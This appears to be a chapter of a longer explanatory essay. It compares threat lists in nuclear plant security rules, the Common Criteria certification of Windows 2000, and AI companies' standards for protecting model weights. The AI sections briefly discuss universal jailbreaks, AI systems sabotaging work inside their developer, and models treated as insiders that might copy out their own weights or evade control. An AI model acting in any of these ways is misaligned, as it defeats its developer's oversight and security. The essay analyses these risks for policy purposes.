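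A regulator has good reasons to consider cost, since no plant can defend against everything, but the stage at which it does so matters. Suppose analysts believe that attackers could bring a weapon that would be very expensive to stop. The regulator can keep the weapon in the threat assessment and leave it off the list of threats plants must defend against, with a written reason. Officials with access to both documents can then see the gap and ask who is covering it. But if the analysts remove the weapon from the assessment, officials can't see the gap, and later readers will assume that no attacker has the weapon.

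GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments so that the analysts would not have to negotiate over their own findings. It also wanted the commissioners, who make the final decision, to develop explicit criteria for that decision. The invoice company has the same problem if the engineer who would have to build an expensive control also decides whether the threat is realistic.

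### Aircraft and other people's threats

The revised list contains no attack from the air, although the hijackers of September 2001 used aircraft as weapons. Congress had told the NRC to consider such attacks, but the NRC decided they were outside the rule's scope. In the final rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the commissioners argued that active defence against aircraft is the job of other federal bodies, such as the military and aviation security agencies. They also held that the list should contain only attackers whom a private guard force could reasonably be required to defeat.

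The NRC treats foreign armies in much the same way. Under a regulation from 1967, when officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, plants do not have to defend against enemies of the United States. In 2007, the NRC clarified that this exclusion covers attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court over aircraft. The State of New York also challenged the rule, and California supported the challenge. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit denied the petition in July 2009, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The court was reviewing whether the NRC had acted lawfully, so its decision is not evidence that the military could intercept an airliner on its way to a reactor.

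A threat may be missing from the guards' list because nobody is responsible for it or because someone else is, and the safety argument has to treat these cases differently. If nobody is responsible for stopping aircraft, the possible damage is residual risk, which someone has to accept openly. If the military is responsible, the safety argument also depends on the claim that the military will stop the aircraft, which needs its own assumptions and tests. The military also has to know it has this responsibility and have the means to carry it out, or the threat is still not covered.

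In 2001, al Qaeda operatives considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they thought someone was protecting the airspace around it. Lyman (2026) recounts this from the 9/11 Commission's report in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, and says the operatives were wrong about the airspace. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit, and has long argued for stronger plant security.

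Since then, the government has made hijacking harder with airport screening and locked cockpit doors, and a March 2009 rule requires plants to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports. Other bodies therefore try to prevent a crash, while the plant prepares to limit the damage. It is much harder to establish how well prevention works for a particular plant than whether its guards can defend its fence.

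An assignment of responsibility can also become outdated as threats change. Lyman points out that the NRC has never required plants to defend against drones either. The NRC's argument is strong for airliners, since nobody wants private guards to shoot them down. It is weaker for a small drone launched from a nearby field, because airport security cannot stop it and the military may have little time to respond.

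### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force inspections, in which a mock enemy tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to release radiation. This equipment is called a target set, the smallest combination whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the inspections worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked through the site, studied its defences and played out attacks on a model of it. They then worked with active-duty members of the military's Special Operations Command to design scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. Mock attackers carried out the scenarios against the plant's guards with simulated weapons, while a separate guard force protected the plant.

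The NRC completed 33 exercises in 18 inspections that year, one of them at a fuel factory.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The site carried out its protective strategy in line with its approved plans | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it first | 1 |
| Ineffective | The site did not show that it could carry out its strategy as approved | 2 |
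| Indeterminate | Something unusual distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |

About 6% of the exercises were ineffective. Since most sites had two exercises, the share of inspected sites with an ineffective one was either 6% or 11%, depending on whether the two ineffective exercises took place at the same site. Between 2018 and 2025, the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year. It rated the resulting findings as very low in security significance, and the details that might explain that rating are not public.

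Earlier results were much worse. According to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating by 1998, and the mock attackers had achieved their goal at 27 of those 57 (47%), even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. The two programmes differ in methods and scoring, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the improvement is large, and it came after the NRC had increased the size of the attacking force that plants must beat. Lyman, a severe critic of the NRC, agrees that security has improved significantly.

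The mock attackers match the design basis threat, so these figures cover only the attacks it lists, and no exercise of this kind tests the defence against aircraft. The guards also know that an attack is coming, which they would not know in a real attack.

The design basis threat includes cyber attack, but the NRC checks plants' defences against it mainly through inspections separate from the mock assaults. Those inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature. For now, good results in the mock assaults are little evidence that plants can stop a cyber attack.

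Plant owners and the NRC have long disagreed over who should run force-on-force tests. Lyman recounts that the NRC ended the testing programme in 1998 under industry pressure and restored it after staff objections reached the press. The industry then proposed that plants test themselves while the NRC watched, and the NRC was moving towards that plan when the 2001 attacks made self-testing politically unpopular. The 2005 Act instead required force-on-force tests at least every three years.

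In April 2026, the commissioners chose something close to the industry's old proposal. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memorandum recording their decision, describes a larger role for plants in designing the scenarios during the current three-year cycle. After that, the NRC will observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself. Lyman considers the change legally dubious under the 2005 Act.

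The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said the labels had encouraged a win-or-lose mentality, and that without them both sides would concentrate on learning. He also expected more realistic scenarios, because plant staff know their own buildings best. He said the NRC would still choose the target.

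Groom has a point that a mock enemy that knows the site well is more realistic, since the listed attackers may have inside help. But the knowledge helps only if the plant uses it to make the mock attack harder to stop, and a plant that fails its own exercise may have to spend money on repairs. Removing the labels would also end the yearly count of ineffective exercises, which is some of the best public evidence that guards can beat the listed attackers. Outsiders could notice a decline only if the NRC replaced the count with another measure.

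### The rule in 2026

The public text of the design basis threat, including all the attacks in the table above, was still in force in July 2026. In June, however, the NRC had proposed large changes to what plants must do about the threat. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) responds to an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The order calls for final rules within 18 months of signing, by late November 2026. Comments closed on 27 July, and Lyman still described the changes as a proposal on 10 September.

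The proposal would still require operating reactors to protect against the design basis threat. Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, but under the proposal they would instead have to prevent a release of radiation above certain dose limits. An attack that melted part of the core but caused doses below those limits would no longer count as a failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that this would allow releases greater than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC replies in effect that the limits still protect the public, and that a common objective is needed for new reactors, some of which have no conventional core.

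The secret details of the list would also matter more. A plant could avoid most physical security requirements by showing that the listed attackers could not cause a release above the limits, even if no guards or operators intervened. This may be sensible for a reactor with strong built-in protection. But if the list understates what attackers can do, the plant would have few guards to make up for the error. Today's rule, by contrast, requires at least ten armed responders whatever the analysis shows.

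The proposal would remove that minimum of ten and let plants rely partly or entirely on the police or other outside forces. Plants would need the commissioners' approval in advance to rely on them entirely. This would assign a threat to outside forces, and the same conditions apply as for aircraft. Lyman doubts that local police could meet those conditions, because they have other duties, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. An exercise could test some of this if the police took part and started from their normal locations.

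Cost is again in dispute, though the NRC has now published its figures. It estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings, with nearly all of the money going to the industry. These totals cover the whole proposal, including changes to drug testing. In the announcement of the proposal (NRC, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". Lyman says their clear objective is to save reactor owners money, but he welcomes one part, which would strengthen protection against the theft of certain nuclear fuels.

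## Windows 2000 under the Common Criteria

The NRC writes one threat list for all nuclear power plants, but a software company usually describes the threats to its own product, so buyers need someone else to check both the description and the product. The Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), sets out how to do this. A developer states what its product defends against, a commercial laboratory evaluates the product against that statement, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The latest major revision, Common Criteria (2022), replaced a version from 2017.

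Microsoft (2002) announced on 29 October 2002 that Windows 2000 had earned a certificate at Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4). The levels run from 1 to 7 and mainly describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product. A buyer has to read two other documents to find out what the evaluators examined it for. The security target sets out the claims for one product. A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems, which lets buyers compare products from different companies.

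### From a threat to a requirement

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an American contractor, wrote the security target for Microsoft. The *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) divides its description of the setting in which customers would use the product into threats, organisational policies and assumptions. A policy is a rule the customer wants enforced whoever the attacker is, for example that users must be accountable for what they do on the system.

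Each entry leads to an objective, and each objective for the product leads to one or more detailed requirements, most of them from the standard's catalogue. One of the threats is a program that imitates the logon screen. Someone leaves it running on an office computer, and it records the password that the next user types. The table shows the objective and requirements that this threat leads to in the security target.

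| Step | Entry for Windows 2000 |
|---|---|
| Threat (T.SPOOF) | Something hostile poses as the system and collects a user's logon details |
| Objective (O.TRUSTED_PATH) | Users can make sure that they are not logging on to an impostor |
| Requirement (FTP_TRP.1) | The system offers a trusted path, a direct line between the user and the operating system, for logging on and unlocking a session |
| Function in the product | The user opens the trusted path before entering a password |

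In Windows 2000, users opened the trusted path by pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete, a key combination that ordinary programs could not intercept.

Evaluators can follow the trace from threats to objectives to find gaps in the defences, or from requirements back to objectives to find features nobody has justified. Some requirements are precise enough that a test could show a product fails to meet them. For example, the profile behind the Windows 2000 evaluation allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a password on a single attempt, and SAIC claimed a stricter limit.

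Policies, like threats, lead to objectives and then to requirements. The accountability policy, for example, leads to an objective about recording users' actions and then to requirements for the log. Assumptions instead lead to objectives for the people who run the system. SAIC assumed that authorised users would cooperate, and traced this to an objective requiring the customer's staff to ensure that users protect their passwords. The evaluators could test whether Windows kept a log but not whether a future customer's employees would cooperate.

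A complete trace also cannot reveal a threat that nobody listed. The National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), written for general-purpose operating systems, contains no explicit threats. It derives its objectives from three policies: only authorised people may use the system, they may reach only the information they need, and they must answer for their actions. SAIC added nine threats for Windows 2000 to help readers understand which attacks the product could address. Several of them just describe a security feature failing, such as unauthorised users tampering with data because the system did not enforce its own restrictions. Every threat had a defence because SAIC chose the threats to match what the product did.

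### What the certificate covered

SAIC also ran the laboratory that evaluated Windows 2000. Under the American scheme, the developer hires and pays the laboratory. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs jointly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, provided the outside check. NIAP's validators, from the non-profit Aerospace Corporation, attended SAIC's meetings and reviewed its test plans and results.

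NIAP's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002) describes how evaluators installed and tested Windows 2000 in five configurations, including a stand-alone workstation and a server that managed a network. They ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each configuration and its manual tests on at least one. They added their own tests, partly for areas they felt Microsoft had missed or covered poorly, and concluded that the two sets of tests together addressed all the security functions. The evaluation also included a search for weaknesses and attempts to break in.

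This is good evidence that the features worked as described. NIAP's certificate applied under conditions taken mostly from the NSA's profile, which was meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The NSA wrote that the profile was not meant to protect against "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers" and did not fully address malicious administrators or developers.

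The assumptions were just as restrictive. Administrators had to be competent and free of hostile intent, and the computers had to be in buildings with controlled access. Any system Windows 2000 communicated with had to be under the same management and security rules, which excluded an ordinary internet connection. SAIC also left email services, web-based applications and firewalls outside the evaluation.

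NIAP's description of the users is harder to reconcile with the profile. The NSA expected authorised users to cooperate, while NIAP warned that users were not expected to be trustworthy and might try to bypass the security controls. The two descriptions are consistent if NIAP meant the casual attempts that the profile covers, such as a clerk trying to open a colleague's files. But a customer who read only NIAP's report could easily have thought that the certificate also covered attacks by a determined employee.

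The security target also left out two things that a strict reading of the profile required, and NIAP had to decide whether this mattered. The first was a filter for choosing in advance which events the system would log. Administrators could choose broad categories, but SAIC claimed to meet only the profile's other requirement, for searching and sorting the log afterwards. NIAP decided that the profile was intended to require one of these features, not necessarily both. This seems reasonable, since either one lets an administrator find the relevant events.

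The other omission was a way to check that the underlying hardware worked as the operating system assumed. Microsoft and SAIC argued that the evaluated product included the hardware, so there was nothing underneath it to check. After considerable discussion, NIAP agreed. Listing the hardware as part of the product brought it into the evaluation but gave customers no way to check their own machines. NIAP published both decisions in its report, so readers could at least judge them.

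The certificate applied only to Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on particular models of Compaq and Dell computers. A customer who installed a later security fix would probably be safer but would no longer be running what SAIC had tested. The EAL4 rating came with an extra requirement that Microsoft have a systematic process for correcting flaws, which gave some confidence in later fixes, though nobody had evaluated them.

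### Shapiro's criticism

Microsoft promoted the certificate heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Microsoft's announcement quoted Richard Clarke, a White House adviser on protecting critical infrastructure, who called the certificate "a great step forward".

Jonathan Shapiro, an operating system security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, received many messages asking what the certificate meant. He answered in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that people couldn't learn anything useful from the level alone. He gave the example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A developer could write a program that very reliably paints it red and have it evaluated at EAL4. The rating would be accurate, but the program would be useless to the customer. Similarly, anyone who took EAL4 as a measure of resistance to attack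 had to check which attacks the profile covered, and it excluded attacks by determined attackers.

Shapiro translated the profile into advice for customers. They should not connect the system to the internet or use email on it, and they should install only software from developers they trusted completely. They would also have little protection against an employee who wanted to harm them. The advice about the internet and email fits the assumption about other systems and the services that SAIC left out. The advice about software depends on a broad reading of the NSA's exclusion of "malicious system development". The exclusion seems to refer to people who build the operating system, but Shapiro also applied it to a virus that Microsoft might ship on a disc by accident. His advice was still sensible because Windows decided what a program could open mainly by checking whose account it was running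 under, so a hostile program could reach whatever its user could reach.

Shapiro (2002) also objected to the wording of the profile, in which the NSA described the setting as one with a "moderate level of risk". In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, an email discussion that followed Microsoft's announcement, he called the word "moderate" very unfortunate. He thought that people in the Common Criteria community exaggerated the levels slightly, which he called "grade inflation", because they worried that others would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

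EAL4 requires more than a review of paperwork, although Shapiro described it as one that did not have to examine the software at all. In the same discussion, Hughes (2002) quoted the standard's description of EAL4, which includes analysis of the low-level design and part of the implementation, as well as an independent search for vulnerabilities. SAIC's tests also went well beyond paperwork. Shapiro was right, however, that EAL4 left most of the code uninspected, and a flaw in that code could survive the evaluation.

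His group was building a rival research system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7 eventually, so he was not a neutral observer. But his main argument is based on the NSA's published text, which readers can check.

### The case for the certificate

The NSA had published the exclusions in the overview of its profile three years before the certificate, and NIAP stated on the first page of its summary that its report was not an endorsement of the product. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) replied that people often misunderstand and overstate what an assurance level means for security. He added that protection profiles are optional and take outside groups a lot of time and effort to write.

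The standard deliberately separates the two questions. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a passage explaining that a higher level gives more confidence that a product performs as advertised, but does not necessarily mean more security. On this view, NIAP answered the question the standard was designed for, and customers who wanted to know whether Windows was safe on the internet needed a different evaluation.

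Microsoft was also following common practice. The NSA had based its profile on C2, a class of security requirements that the Department of Defense published in 1985. Luman (2002), in the same email discussion, considered EAL4 with this profile roughly equivalent to the old C2 rating and said that most vendors of C2-rated Unix systems were now seeking the same new certificate. Shapiro acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating systems had yet been standardised. He also acknowledged that commercial Unix-based systems and Linux were no better on this measure, although he thought they were harder to break into.

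These are good answers to anyone who calls the certificate false. A worm from the internet would have broken the assumption about other systems, but it would not have made the claim false. The same was true of the company card that the invoice agent found. The answers are much less useful to an office that used Windows 2000 for email and web browsing, because the claim did not apply there.

Raising the assurance level could not solve this problem, because a higher level only gave customers more confidence in the same limited claim. The profile required only EAL3, but SAIC chose EAL4 for two reasons. It wanted the highest level that was feasible with current development practices, and it argued that EAL4 was enough because users would be cooperative, administrators would not be hostile, and the machines would be physically protected. EAL4 was therefore not evidence of protection against hostile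 users, since SAIC had justified the level by assuming that users would cooperate.

Printing the profile's name next to the level would have been a modest improvement. Shapiro considered "CAPP/EAL4", which uses the profile's initials, the most accurate way to write the result. Buyers would still have had to look up the profile, but they would have known it existed.

### Scoring the effort an attack needs

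The certificate did include one claim about the strength of attackers. For EAL4, the evaluators had to establish that Windows 2000 could resist someone with a "low attack potential". Attack potential is the total effort an attack requires. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, breaks it down into factors that include the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment.

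The evaluator gives each factor points and adds them up. A higher total means a harder attack. The official values are in an annex to the standard's evaluation manual, currently Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Evaluators of smartcards use different tables and values, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices. The example below uses an invented scale from 0 to 5 to score an attack on the invoice company's payment service, first when a specialist carries it out and then after someone has published a tool that automates most of it.

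| Factor | Specialist working alone | Points | With the published tool | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | 3 | One hour | 0 |
| Expertise | Specialist | 4 | Basic computer skills | 1 |
| Knowledge | Internal design details | 3 | None beyond the tool | 0 |
| Access | An employee's login | 2 | An employee's login | 2 |
| Equipment | Ordinary laptop | 0 | Ordinary laptop | 0 |
| **Total** | | **12** | | **3** |

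Suppose the payment service has to resist every attack that scores 8 points or less. The specialist's attack scores 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 12, so the service can pass even though the attack would work. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, says that evaluators are not expected to test whether attackers could exploit weaknesses that need more than the required attack potential. It treats these weaknesses as residual vulnerabilities, a form of residual risk. Once the tool is public, the same attack scores 3 and the service fails, even though its code has not changed.

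Smartcard evaluators address part of this problem by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out. In the example, nearly all the effort goes into finding the attack, and only the first attacker has to do that.

An AI system that could do the specialist's work would lower the score much as the tool does. The evaluator would have to decide which AI systems an attacker could use and how much expertise they supplied, and review that decision whenever a new model appeared. If the attacker is the invoice agent itself, the points for access should be close to zero as well.

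People who work on certification have begun to ask whether, as AI agents develop, it still makes sense to approach product certification in the same way. The question appears in the programme for ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), a session at the standard's annual conference in Rome on 30 September, and concerns certification in general rather than attack scores.

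Evaluators already assume that some of their evidence goes out of date. Under the Swedish guidance, they should search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed between their last search and the final version of their report. A certificate can remain valid for far longer than 30 days. *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*, an entry in the sec-certs research database of security certificates, lists the certificate as valid from October 2002 to September 2012.

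## Rules that name who might steal model weights

The laboratory that evaluated Windows 2000 had to show that the system could resist attackers with a low attack potential. Several AI companies have since built security standards in a similar way. They name the attackers they intend to keep out, such as criminal gangs or foreign intelligence services, and choose their defences to match.

These standards protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which encode nearly all of its abilities. A company's gates work only on the copies it controls, so someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers without gates or monitoring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps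 the weights secure.

### Why companies guard the weights

Several of the standards borrow from RAND (2024), a study of weight security by an American non-profit research organisation. Weights are far more expensive to make than to use. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture (its structure before training), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

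Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file. If the file is 2 terabytes and the servers can send out at most 1 megabyte per second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. The company can't disconnect the servers, because customers use the model over the internet. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

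### RAND's tiers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five tiers by resources and abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, places opportunistic criminals who want money in the lowest tier. The third tier is broad and includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The fifth consists of states' best-resourced operations, which even the most advanced states carry out infrequently. Attackers in each tier can do everything that those in lower tiers can.

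Each tier of attackers has a matching security level, which is the protection a company needs to keep those attackers out. To work out what the levels require, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public.

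| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate weakness in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the data |
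| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking a supplier that holds company information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each tier, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If *f(v, k)* is the score of vector *v* for tier *k*, defences against that vector start at security level

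*L(v)* = the smallest *k* for which *f(v, k)* > 1.

Suppose wiretapping scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five tiers. Defences against it start at level 4, so a company aiming for level 3 can leave them out. RAND found eight vectors that are probably infeasible for the lowest three tiers but feasible for the fourth or fifth. It adjusted the levels after further consultation, partly because any single defence can fail and companies need several layers.

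The scores describe one operation by the most capable attackers in a tier, against an average technology company with only basic defences. The risk to the company is higher if many groups try.

The experts agreed less about the two highest tiers than about the others. RAND warns that known cases understate what states can do, because most of their operations stay secret and many continue for years before anyone finds them. It also warns against rating an attack by its total cost, since a state that has already built the tools can reuse them cheaply.

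Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for leading AI companies, which would have to pay for the defences. The nuclear industry was in a similar position when it commented on the design basis threat, although RAND's levels are not binding.

RAND has since applied the method to the research ideas behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 attack vectors and again matches five levels to five tiers of attacker. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can reveal one in a brief conversation. RAND calls this framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. It sets out what a company would need to stop a given attacker, but leaves open which attackers the company should plan for.

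Google DeepMind has made that choice by linking the levels to what its models can do. In the version of its policy that METR quotes, it recommends level 2 for models that reach its first thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that reach its threshold for accelerating AI research, and level 4 for models that reach its threshold for automating that research. It adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4.

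### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The standard aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the policy specified which attackers this covered.

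| Attacker | Status under ASL-3, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Covered |
| Terrorist organisations | Covered |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covered |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Covered |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Excluded |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks from unknown flaws | Excluded |
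| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Covered |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Excluded |
| Employees whom a state has compromised | Excluded |

Anthropic excluded the strongest outsiders because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because they were too hard to stop. This is plausible for a government that already employs weapons scientists, but only if the thief keeps the weights. If a state programme stole the model and then sold or lost it, terrorists could obtain it without getting past Anthropic's defences.

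### The change to the insider rule

The exclusions for employees were much narrower until 14 May 2025. In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. On 22 May, eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it had activated the ASL-3 standard. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under that standard, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

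The new wording called the excluded employees with access "sophisticated", but it defined the term by access, not skill. A junior engineer who could request an hour's access to the relevant systems would count as a sophisticated risk, even though a brilliant hacker in the sales department would count as a basic one. Anthropic (2026), its public log of policy updates, describes plans from October 2024 to replace permanent, highly privileged access to weights with temporary access that requires a justification and approval. This arrangement is a gate, and the May 2025 change excluded the people who would regularly pass through it. The gate may work well against them, but the standard no longer required Anthropic to show this.

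In the log, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He pointed out that outsiders did not know what share of employees could get access, and that the policy did not explain what counted as a system that processes weights. Anthropic did publish the new text, a marked-up comparison with the old one and its reasons for the change. The timing is consistent with the company having found that it could not meet the earlier wording, but does not prove this.

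The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. In the weapons scenarios that ASL-3 addresses, large numbers of people gain access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, than through theft. It also argued that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, too few to affect the risk significantly. For models that automate research, its main concern was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

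Theft by an employee may still matter even if Anthropic is right that a jailbreak is more likely. The argument about numbers depends on the figure that Greenblatt said was missing. If each employee with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be about 2% with twenty such employees and about 18% with two hundred. A single thief could also produce the scenario that Anthropic describes by publishing the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that addressing it deserved significant effort.

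Anthropic also runs models on other companies' computers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that a cloud provider's staff are not Anthropic's "insiders", so the exclusion does not apply and the standard has to cover them. The policy gives this reading some support because it required Anthropic to document how models in partners' environments would meet the same criteria. It did not define "insider" precisely enough to settle the matter.

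### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. In the new text, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but does not repeat the list of covered and excluded attackers. Anthropic says that specific lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, so it now prefers to state what argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should address.

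The policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors.

| What the AI system can do | Attackers in the industry recommendation | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
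| Replace the scarce experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups, probably requiring about RAND level 4 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage, using its wide access inside an organisation | The AI system | Report on the system's abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Top-tier states, all insiders and the AI system, probably requiring about RAND level 4 | Research stronger security, and log and analyse all critical AI development |

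*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments Anthropic would meet alone. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to them unilaterally, because the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

The list of possible attackers again includes insiders with full access, including the chief executive, but only in a recommendation for the most capable models. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes monitoring insiders, a term it applies to "humans as well as AI systems themselves", so the model is also treated as a possible attacker. By contrast, none of RAND's 38 attack vectors describes a model that sends out its own weights.

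The recommended list also depends on regulation. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible, industry-wide safety regime don't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the regime collapsed, each company would have to add the others to its list, even if those companies' abilities had not changed.

### The European code and OpenAI's answer

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Each company that signs it agrees to set a security goal stating which threat actors its security measures address. Others can then question the company's choice of attackers.

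The code's general commitment on security, which METR quotes, concerns risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". It describes events without naming who causes them. Copying a model's weights to an outside server would seem to be an unauthorised release whether an employee or the model itself did it. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR also quotes, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". The phrase clearly includes employees, but it is less certain whether a model can be an internal party.

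OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, responds to both sets of rules and serves as the public summary of a longer document that the company keeps under the European code. Its security chapter describes encrypting the weights, requiring several people to approve access, limiting how quickly staff can use interfaces to the weights, and testing by outside specialists. It does not sort outside attackers into tiers or specify which of them these measures should stop, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI aims to keep out a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The longer document may specify this for regulators.

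Insiders are the only attackers with their own heading in OpenAI's framework. Under it, OpenAI lists background screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity, and says it runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. A sandbox can limit both what an employee does with a model and what the model itself does, so OpenAI may be treating its models as possible insiders here. Elsewhere, the framework covers the risk that a model evades its developer's control or does something that would be theft if a person did it, but it does not explicitly connect that risk to the theft of weights.

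### Attackers or attack paths

Outsiders can easily read and compare lists of attackers. In the policies METR quotes, xAI claims its security is sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, and Microsoft promises protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for high-risk models. A customer or regulator who knows nothing about the companies' networks can still see that neither promise covers a determined state.

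Security levels with the same number can have very different aims. Level 2 at G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, should make theft highly unlikely even by terrorists and state-sponsored organisations. Google DeepMind uses levels in line with RAND's, and RAND's level 2 is meant for attackers weaker than those in the tier that includes terrorists.

Knowing which attacker a company names also doesn't let us determine which paths to the weights it has closed. A company could sincerely claim to resist organised crime while a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected test server. "Organised crime" has no exact list of abilities, unlike the Dolev-Yao attacker in cryptography, so testers must decide for themselves which attacks the claim covers unless the company adopts something like RAND's scores.

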